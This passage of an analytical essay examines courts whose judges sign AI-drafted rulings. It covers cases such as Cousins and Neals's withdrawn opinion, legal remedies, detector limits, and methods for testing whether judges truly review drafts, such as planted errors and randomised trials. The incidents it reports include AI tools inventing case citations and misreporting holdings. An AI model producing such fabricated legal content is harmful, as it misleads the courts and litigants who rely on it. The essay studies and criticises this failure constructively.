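Also in July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out errors. Unlike in *Cousins*, the cited cases were real, but the opinion misreported the outcomes of some and attributed quotations to them that they do not contain. Neals later told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT. He and Wingate both said that their rulings had skipped the usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. Withdrawing the opinion was the cleaner response, because it left the motion undecided until Neals issued a new opinion, whereas Wingate corrected the text of his ruling while its result stayed in force.

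In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the judge's ruling still contained a chatbot's message that the section was ready to copy and paste. The appeal court held that a judge may not delegate his decision to software, and it ordered a new trial before a different judge. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a remedy for delegation itself, because the appeal judges did not need to find a false citation. But they could act only because the message was left in. If the judge had deleted it, the ruling would have looked normal, even though he had put no more thought into it.

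Judges also sign drafts from the parties without checking them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer prepared an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that someone had used generative AI but did not establish this. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California judge signed one side's draft order, which contained false citations. A court that bans AI in its own chambers can still issue AI-written rulings if its judges sign lawyers' drafts without checking them.

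### What each remedy examines

A request to correct the text concerns its accuracy and gives the judge no particular reason to reopen the result. In the debt claim, the borrower would probably notice the finding that his letter acknowledged the debt, because he wrote the letter. If he asked for a correction, the judge might reread the letter and dismiss the claim, or she might delete the sentence and leave the order to pay in place, much as Wingate did.

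An appeal goes further, because the appeal judges ask whether the law and the evidence support the ruling. They could vacate the judgment against the borrower after reading the letter. But American appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and under *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* that deference extends to findings she adopted word for word. They would almost certainly leave the twelve monthly instalments in place, whether or not she considered the borrower's income, because the instalments lie within her discretion.

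Reassignment depends on whether one judge can consider one case afresh. The Fifth Circuit reassigned *Fitch* to another judge, but that remedy does not require anyone to review the first judge's other orders. If a clerk had used the same tool to prepare ten rulings and only one contained an obvious fabrication, the other nine would stand.

Discipline is the only remedy that directly addresses the judge's behaviour. In the US federal courts, anyone can file a misconduct complaint, but the chief judge of the circuit may dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. This limit protects judicial independence, since losing parties would otherwise use complaints as a second appeal. It also makes a complaint about an unread draft unlikely to succeed. Signing a draft without reading it is conduct, but the complainant's only evidence is usually the ruling, which is hard to criticise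 without attacking its merits.

So far, the known consequences have fallen mainly on people other than the judges. The Georgia court fined a lawyer, and Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over his clerk's conduct. But the Chubut court referred its judge to the province's highest court for possible discipline. There is a fair argument for restraint in punishing judges, because a judge who expects punishment for admitting to AI use has a strong reason to stay silent. Wingate's letter, despite its gaps, is one of the few detailed accounts of how such an error happened.

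### Errors that leave no mark

Each of these remedies began with something visible on the page. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides false legal citations into five kinds. By searching a database, software can detect cases that do not exist and citations that lead to a different case from the one named. A person or a program has to read the decision to find the other three, which are wrong page references, misquotations, and real cases that do not support the point. The related paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), describes the last kind as the hardest to create artificially for a test, so the researchers took real examples from language models.

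*Cousins* belongs to the easiest kind, and Neals's opinion to the harder ones. The invented declarations in Mississippi fit none of the five kinds because they were errors about the case file, but a careful reader with the file could find every one. Checking the draft in the debt claim line by line, however, would not reveal that it lacks a paragraph on the default fee, or that the judge never considered any terms other than twelve instalments.

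Lists of known failures give a distorted picture of how carefully judges check AI drafts. Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions on AI fabrications, which had reached 1,398 cases at one count. Most concern filings by litigants or their lawyers. He notes that the database does not track all use of AI in court filings. It also cannot include a plausible draft that a judge accepted without thinking. A court that has never appeared on such a list may have careful judges, or it may have software that no longer invents cases. The second explanation becomes more likely as models improve, so the absence of scandals becomes weaker evidence that anyone is checking.

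Without a visible error, appeal judges have little to go on but suspicion, as in the Fifth Circuit's footnote about Judge Rodriguez.

### The rule against questioning judges

American law generally forbids asking the judge under oath whether she read the letter before she signed it, though that would be the obvious way to find out. The leading case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), arose from a long dispute over the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for agents at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the record he had studied and how far he had consulted his subordinates.

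Those are almost exactly the questions that a litigant would want to ask about an AI draft. The Supreme Court held that the lawyers should never have been allowed to ask them. It reasoned that judges may not be questioned in this way and extended the same protection to the Secretary. The principle later invoked in Raddatz, "The one who decides must hear", comes from a 1936 decision in the same dispute. The stockyard litigation produced both a duty to consider the evidence and a rule that makes a breach of that duty very hard to prove.

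The rule against questioning judges about their thinking has good reasons behind it. If losing parties could do so, many would, judgments would never quite be final, and a judge might start to decide cases with her future testimony in mind. People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasoning. A judge anchored by a draft's figure of 24 months could sincerely testify that she had chosen it herself.

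The protection has limits. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed questions to officials who had made formal findings if there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. For judges, courts distinguish between mental processes and historical facts. In *Washington v. Strickland* (1982), the Fifth Circuit accepted that a judge may testify about relevant events but not about how he reached his decision. Whether and when a clerk used Perplexity looks like a historical fact, but whether the draft persuaded the judge is a mental process. How carefully the judge read the file falls between the two, and *Morgan* treated that question as off limits.

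In *Fitch*, the rule meant that no one could require Wingate to testify about whether the false citations had influenced him, so the appeals court relied on how a judge in his position could be expected to react. Because the case went to a new judge, the court did not need to determine whether the citations had in fact influenced Wingate.

Grassley obtained more information by letter than the state had obtained by motion, because *Morgan* does not stop a judge from answering voluntarily. But a senator's letter is an awkward substitute for a legal procedure, because the senator chooses which rulings to ask about and may well choose those he dislikes politically. The borrower in the debt claim could not realistically interest a Senate committee in his letter.

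### What AI detectors can show

If nobody can question the judge, a suspicious litigant might run her judgment through a detector, a program that estimates whether software wrote a text, but the result would establish little. In a study published in November 2026, Stanford researchers examined complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, in two California and two Oklahoma counties. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings.

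Machine-written text is hard to detect in court decisions partly because of legal language. Detectors look for traits common in machine-written text, and legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leave fewer clues. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal text.

The researchers got better results by estimating how common AI text was across a whole group of complaints. They compared filings in which courts had found AI fabrications, and which AI had therefore almost certainly helped write, with filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated what share of recent complaints looked more like the first group. La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA* puts the 2026 share at 38% in Santa Clara and 36% in San Francisco, excluding debt collection. Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to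 72% in 2026, compared with 34% for complaints signed by lawyers.

*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal complaints, takes a similar approach with simpler clues, such as how much sentence length varies. It finds a net increase of 9.8% in flagged complaints since AI tools became available, but calls its measure a proxy, not a detector of actual AI use. Both studies can estimate how many complaints in a county involved AI, but they cannot reliably identify which ones. A litigant who wants to challenge a judgment needs evidence about that particular judgment.

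Nobody appears to have tested this detection method on judgments, where detection would probably be harder because judges edit drafts and some tools imitate a judge's earlier writing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors were less accurate on text that mixed human and machine writing. In another study, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Detectors also wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers more often, so a court that relied on them might suspect the wrong judges.

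Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show a litigant whether the judge had considered the case herself. Suppose one judge reads the whole file in the bookkeeper's case, settles on 18 months because of the early confession, and has software write up her reasons. The detector would flag her judgment. It would not flag the judgment of a colleague who reads only the AI draft, accepts its 24 months, and rewrites the reasons in her own words because she dislikes the draft's style.

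## How can a court tell whether judges really review drafts, and help them to do so?

A finished judgment rarely shows whether the judge examined the case, and litigants usually cannot question her about it. The court that supplies the drafts can find out more, because it can keep every draft, compare it with the signed ruling and test how often its judges catch mistakes. A court learns more from such tests about its judges as a group than about any one ruling. For example, it might learn that its judges miss a third of serious errors, but not whether a particular judge opened the borrower's letter in the debt claim.

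### Two courts with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of drafts that judges change or reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show whether judges review the drafts. Suppose Court A and Court B each receive 1,000 AI drafts, of which 50 are wrong. The judges in Court A read the files and reject 40 of the wrong drafts and 10 correct ones. The judges in Court B read nothing and reject 50 drafts at random. Both courts have an override rate of 5%, but since only one draft in twenty is wrong, Court B's rejections will include only two or three wrong drafts on average.

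| | Court A | Court B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 40 | 2.5 |
| Right drafts rejected | 10 | 47.5 |
| Wrong drafts that become judgments | 10 | 47.5 |

Both courts have an override rate of 5%, yet Court B issues nearly five times as many wrong judgments.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real signs of trouble from everything else. A court using this approach would measure how often judges reject wrong drafts and how often they reject right ones. In Court A these rates are 80% and about 1%. In Court B both are 5%, so the review does nothing to separate wrong drafts from right ones.

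The override rate still has some use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends comparing it with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. A court whose judges never override such a machine should worry. But the comparison cannot show that a court is doing well. Court B would pass perfectly, since its override rate and the machine's error rate are both 5%. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the judges may have stopped reading.

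Turning the rate at which judges change drafts into a target would be a mistake. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes official guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A judge could meet that standard without really reviewing the drafts, by rewording a sentence in one out of every twenty.

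### Drafts with planted errors

To measure how many wrong drafts its judges catch, a court has to know which drafts are wrong. The most direct way is to put errors in some of them on purpose. Similarly, airport software projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener who spots it that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

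In the debt claim, the court could start with a correct draft and insert the false finding that the borrower's letter acknowledged the debt. If the judge signed the altered draft, the system would block the judgment, show her the error and give her the original draft.

The choice of planted errors matters. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that the threat images projected into X-rays of bags sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the test less effective. For judges, a citation to an invented case would be too easy a test. A court should also plant misreadings of letters and, above all, omissions, such as a missing paragraph on the default fee. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets help people find rare real targets that look different from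 the planted ones. The same question arises for judges, because a judge who has learned to look for misread letters may still overlook a missing annex.

The main ethical problem is that the court deliberately shows a judge a false statement about a litigant. The judge may still half-believe it after the correction, and a technical failure could turn the test into a wrongful order. Courts should therefore never plant errors in urgent cases or in cases about someone's liberty. A safer version uses closed cases that judges decided on paper, with the names and dates changed, and mixes them in with the live files. This puts no litigant at risk, but judges spend time on cases that are not live, and the method does not work for cases with a hearing.

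An openly announced exercise would be simpler still, but judges may read more carefully when they know that someone is testing them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. As a reasonable compromise, the court could tell judges that the programme exists but not which drafts it affects, which would also benefit litigants if it made judges more careful all year.

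Planted errors are a poor way to grade individual judges. If a judge catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If a whole court catches 320 out of 400, the range narrows to roughly 76% to 84%. Reporting only the court's overall result and giving each judge's score to her alone also protects judicial independence, because a court president who could order remedial training based on 20 drafts would have a new way to pressure colleagues.

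### Cases decided without a draft

A court cannot use planted errors to detect the influence of a lawful proposal, such as the 24 months in the bookkeeper's case, because there is no error to catch. It needs to compare cases decided with and without drafts. It could withhold the draft in one case out of ten, chosen at random, and let the judge decide the case and write the decision without one. If sentences for similar thefts averaged 23 months with drafts and 19 without, the drafts would be the likely cause of the difference.

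This method measures only influence, so the court would still have to ask whether 19 or 23 months was closer to what the legislature intended. If sentences for comparable offences have a standard deviation of six months, about 50 cases in each group would usually be enough to detect a shift of three and a half months. Detecting a one-month shift would take more than 500 in each group, which few courts could find for a single type of offence.

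Parties whose cases are randomly assigned no draft may wait longer for a ruling. This unequal treatment is easier to defend while nobody knows whether drafts make rulings better or worse. The Dane County test of risk scores raised the same issue. If early results clearly favoured one group, the court would have to stop the experiment. Deciding some cases without drafts also keeps judges practising the work they are supposed to check, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine.

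### How a trial can change what it measures

The way a court hands out drafts in such a trial may affect how much its judges rely on them. Most trials assume that showing a judge a recommendation in one case has no effect on her next case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu, drops that assumption. In its model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from what she would have decided alone depends on what she has seen before.

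They consider three influences on how often a judge follows the software's recommendations. She follows them more often when she receives them in a larger share of her cases. She follows them less often when a larger share of them are "high risk" warnings, because she can act on only so many, and after she has seen the software make mistakes.

In an invented example, two judges take part in a trial of AI drafts, and each is more likely to follow a draft the more often she receives one. In 10% of cases, the draft proposes prison where the judge alone would have imposed a fine, and in the rest they agree. When they disagree, the judge follows the draft with a probability of 20%, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of her earlier cases that came with a draft. If both judges receive drafts in half of their cases, that probability is 40%, and drafts change the outcome in 4% of the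 cases that have them. If one judge receives drafts in every case and the other in none, the first judge's probability is 60%, and drafts change the outcome in 6% of her cases. Both trials cover the same number of cases with a draft, but a court that plans to put a draft in every file needs to know the higher figure.

The second influence works in the opposite direction. If judges tire of warnings, a trial that shows them in only some cases will overstate the effect of showing them in every case. The third makes planted errors harder to use, because each error the court reveals may make judges trust the software less. A court that planted many errors would be measuring judges who were more suspicious than usual.

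Raji and Liu tested their model on data from the Dane County trial, in which a single judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. They simulated more judges and varied how often each received the score. The estimated effect on decisions changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the model determined how the simulated judges behaved, these results show how misleading a trial could be but do not measure how misleading real trials have been.

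Courts should randomise judges as well as cases. A court with thirty judges could give drafts to ten judges in all their cases, to ten in half their cases, and to ten in none. A judge who sees drafts in some cases may learn the software's usual 24 months and apply it in cases she is supposed to decide without a draft. The ten judges who get no drafts would avoid this problem. But judges differ in severity and experience, so comparing groups of ten gives much less certainty than comparing thousands of randomised cases. Small courts would have to pool their trials.

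### Blind second review

A court can also ask a second judge to decide a sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the drafts or the first judge's rulings. This finds real errors, including omissions, without requiring anyone to plant false statements.

Two competent people may disagree, however, so a difference between them does not prove that the first was wrong. When Worledge and colleagues had law students audit debt cases in Los Angeles, the students' agreement ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the legal requirement. The team considered this too low for some requirements and added a third reading of every file. Those questions had correct answers. When there is no single correct answer, as with a sentence or a payment plan, the court could only look for a pattern, such as judges with drafts consistently choosing longer sentences than second reviewers.

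Three readings at 14.1 minutes each take about 42 minutes per case. At that rate, auditing 1% of the 30,000 requests that the Los Angeles court reviews each year would take about 210 hours. A large court could spare that time, but auditing a long trial would take far longer, and the second reviewer would not have heard the witnesses testify.

The court also has to decide in advance what happens when the second reviewer finds a mistake. If the review takes place before the judgment goes out, the parties wait longer. If it takes place afterwards, the court may learn that a borrower is paying a debt that had expired. It would be wrong only to record the error, so the court needs a way to tell the borrower and reopen the case.

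### Deciding first, neutral summaries and opposed drafts

A court learns only the size of the problem by measuring it. The safeguards against it address different causes of deference, and three are meant mainly to reduce anchoring.

The most promising method is to have the judge decide before she sees the draft. The software could ask her to enter an outcome and two or three reasons, and only then open the draft. Green cites studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they worked with algorithms, although those studies did not involve judges reading draft rulings. The court could also compare the judge's entries with the rulings she signs. If she enters a sentence of 18 months and then signs a draft that imposes 24, the court can tell that she changed her mind, but not whether she was persuaded by a good argument in the draft or influenced by the number itself.

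Requiring a judge to enter her own view before she can see the draft takes away most of the time she would have saved on reading, and busy judges may type in a guess to unlock it. A judge who has written down her first view may also defend it too stubbornly. The court should therefore treat the entry as a private working note that she is free to abandon.

A milder measure is to give the judge a summary of the facts and arguments without a proposed outcome, as with Schlegel's neutral memorandum. This removes the number that could anchor her, but the software still selects the facts in the summary. Green reports experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk in simulated decisions. In the bookkeeper's case, a summary that dwells on the breach of trust could similarly lead the judge to give it more weight, even without mentioning a sentence.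 There is little evidence for this safeguard, since Green lists support without specific recommendations only as a promising idea to evaluate. The judge or her staff must also still write the ruling or request a draft later.

Giving a judge two drafts with opposite outcomes reduces anchoring to one result. Unlike the other two measures, it also gives her a text ready whichever way she decides, whereas a judge who rejects a single draft has to write its replacement. That makes it easier to reject a draft when she is short of time. But she has twice as much to read, and a well-written draft for the losing side can make an easy case look difficult. No experiment appears to have tested the method on judges. Schlegel suggests a variant that takes less work, which is to ask the software what facts one party emphasises and the other ignores.

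### Links, disclosure and time to read

Citations that link to the case file make a draft easier to check. A judge who can open the borrower's letter with one click is more likely to read it than one who has to search the whole file. The evidence for this safeguard is better than for most, because of the research on explanations that people can check. The trial with law students adds little, because the group that saw citations also saw recommendations, so nobody can tell how much the citations contributed.

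Links take the judge almost no effort to use once the vendor has built them properly, but they can only lead to things the draft mentions. Courts could ask vendors to add a list of the documents that the draft does not cite. In the debt claim, this list would include the annex with the €900 fee.

Disclosure to the parties addresses the same gap in another way, because the parties usually know what is in the file. The court has to show them the draft while they can still respond, as it would with a magistrate judge's recommendation or a tentative ruling. A note in the judgment that the judge used AI comes too late and gives them too little information. The use of recommendations and tentative rulings doesn't test whether parties catch software errors.

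Disclosing drafts would add a round of submissions to cases that courts want to speed up. It would also do little in Los Angeles debt collection cases, where hardly any defendants respond. The early adopters NCSC interviewed also worried about negative public perception. Courts have reason to address that worry by explaining their safeguards, but it is a poor justification for hiding a draft from the person it concerns.

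Links and disclosure help only if the judge has time to use them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a process should not rely on a person's review if she has less time than a competent reviewer needs. A court could time judges as they carefully review a sample of files, then limit the number of drafts per day accordingly. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

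Based on the Los Angeles audit, raising the time for each default request from four minutes to the 14 that the students spent would take roughly another 5,000 hours a year, the work of about three full-time attorneys. That seems a modest amount of time if it prevented most of the default judgments that the court should not have granted, though the audit does not prove that it would. Protecting time for review also uses up part of the saving that led the court to buy the software, and a court under financial pressure will be tempted to cut that time first.

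### Records without penalties

A court could store the original draft, the final ruling and the changes between them. This record can make a judge answerable for accepting a draft as well as for departing from it, which reduces the protection from blame that a recommendation gives her. The laboratory work on accountability gives some support for this.

The system should log acceptances in the same way as departures, because otherwise a judge can stay out of the record by agreeing with the draft. Records also help a court improve the tool. Schlegel recommends that chambers note every error the software makes and review the patterns once a month. Green wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities, which would have revealed the pattern among Kentucky's bail judges sooner. But the records also create a detailed history of how each judge works, which a minister, a litigant or an ambitious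 court president might want to see. A judicial body should therefore control access, and the court should delete the records after a fixed period.

A rule against penalties for departing from drafts addresses the same cause more directly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has advised that reviewers should be able to act "without fear of repercussions", as the law firm Fox Rothschild summarizes it in *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). A court can adopt such a rule at no cost, but it is hard to enforce, and judges may suspect that overrides counted in a promotion decision even if nobody mentioned them.

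Less obviously, the rule also protects bad departures. Green points to judges in several American jurisdictions who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. For judges that would be a mistake, because it would make agreeing with the draft easier than rejecting it and give a supervisor a say in the ruling. It would be better to require good reasons for every decision, whether or not it follows the draft, and leave bad decisions to be corrected on appeal.

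### Cases that should not get a draft

The surest way to prevent a draft from influencing a decision is not to produce one. Green suggests sorting decisions by how much individual discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the task. Where discretion matters greatly, Green would have people decide alone unless the algorithm is reliable and rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. Green would rely mainly on an algorithm only where it is reliable and the decision needs little discretion. Courts could not go that far in countries whose constitutions reserve judging for judges, but they could begin using drafts for these low-discretion decisions.

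Under this scheme, the judge should not get a draft of the bookkeeper's sentence, but might get one on the time limit in the debt claim. Support for the scheme comes from principle and research on anchoring, not from a test of the scheme itself. Courts would also lose drafts in some of the cases that take judges longest, along with any gain in consistency.

A court can limit the software to certain parts of a decision as well as to certain cases. In the debt claim, it could let the software draft the findings on the letter and leave the terms of payment blank for the judge to fill in. This would take the judge a few more minutes per case, but would prevent thousands of cases from being decided by a default of twelve instalments.

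### Green's case against relying on human review

Green doubts that such safeguards can make human review as reliable as policymakers assume. He examined 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world on government use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others stressed human discretion, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Second, requiring human review makes a faulty tool look acceptable, because politicians and the public assume that someone will catch its mistakes.

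Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. Worried about errors and bias in the score, the court required a written list of concerns to accompany it and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so. He thinks a court that did not trust the score should have kept it from judges until it was better.

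Green's dilemma is less serious for AI drafts, because a draft can be useful just by saving the judge typing, even if it changes no outcome. But courts that also promise greater consistency or accuracy face the dilemma in full, since drafts cannot improve either without changing some rulings.

Green also worries that the wrong people will be blamed for errors. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief spoke of sloppy investigative work. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use a system with a known record of errors. Courts could easily do the same. Wingate attributed his faulty order to a lapse in human oversight, and a court that gives judges forty drafts to sign by Friday could explain their errors the same way. Gaube and colleagues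 describe the underlying problem as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

The main reply to Green's criticism is that review sometimes works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss the criticism and conclude that the evidence is mixed, since people have also caught errors by automated systems. They argue that oversight is effective if the reviewer has the power to change the result, knows enough about the situation, can control her own actions and attention, and wants to do the job properly. A judge's formal freedom to reject a draft meets only the first of these conditions. She may lack knowledge because the draft omits an annex, attention because it is her thirtieth file of the day, or motivation because she wants to get through her files.

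The problem is probably smaller for some drafts than Green's evidence suggests. He argues that it is harder to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make one's own, and much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision has to be made, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence. A judge reviewing a draft can look up what the borrower wrote. Worledge and colleagues, whose students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, suggest using such tools where people can check an answer faster than they can find it. Sentencing does not fit that description, so Green's argument remains strong there.

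Green calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve review, so he and his critics differ mainly over what to assume until there is more evidence. Green would presume that review fails, and would require an agency to justify its tool in writing, test it first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use it, and publish the results. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology for the city's departments.

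It seems right to make the court prove that judges catch a drafting tool's errors, because the court chooses the tool, sets the workload and holds the data, while the borrower can do none of these things. An elected body could refuse to fund the tool until the court has shown this, but it should not supervise individual rulings.

Paperwork alone would not meet that burden. In May 2026 the EDPS published a checklist on human intervention. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether an organisation has logs, performance indicators, trained users and operators with authority to override the system. A court could truthfully tick every item and still resemble Court B. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests under Article 14 of the EU AI Act will range from such checklists to experiments on whether oversight works,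 and notes that the experiments need expertise in studying users. Most courts lack that expertise and would need help from universities or a shared judicial institute.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. A court should also decide before launch which results would make it withdraw the drafts, for instance if judges who receive them reach the wrong outcome more often than judges who do not. It should do this early because it will find a bad result much easier to explain away once it has paid for the software and cut its staff.
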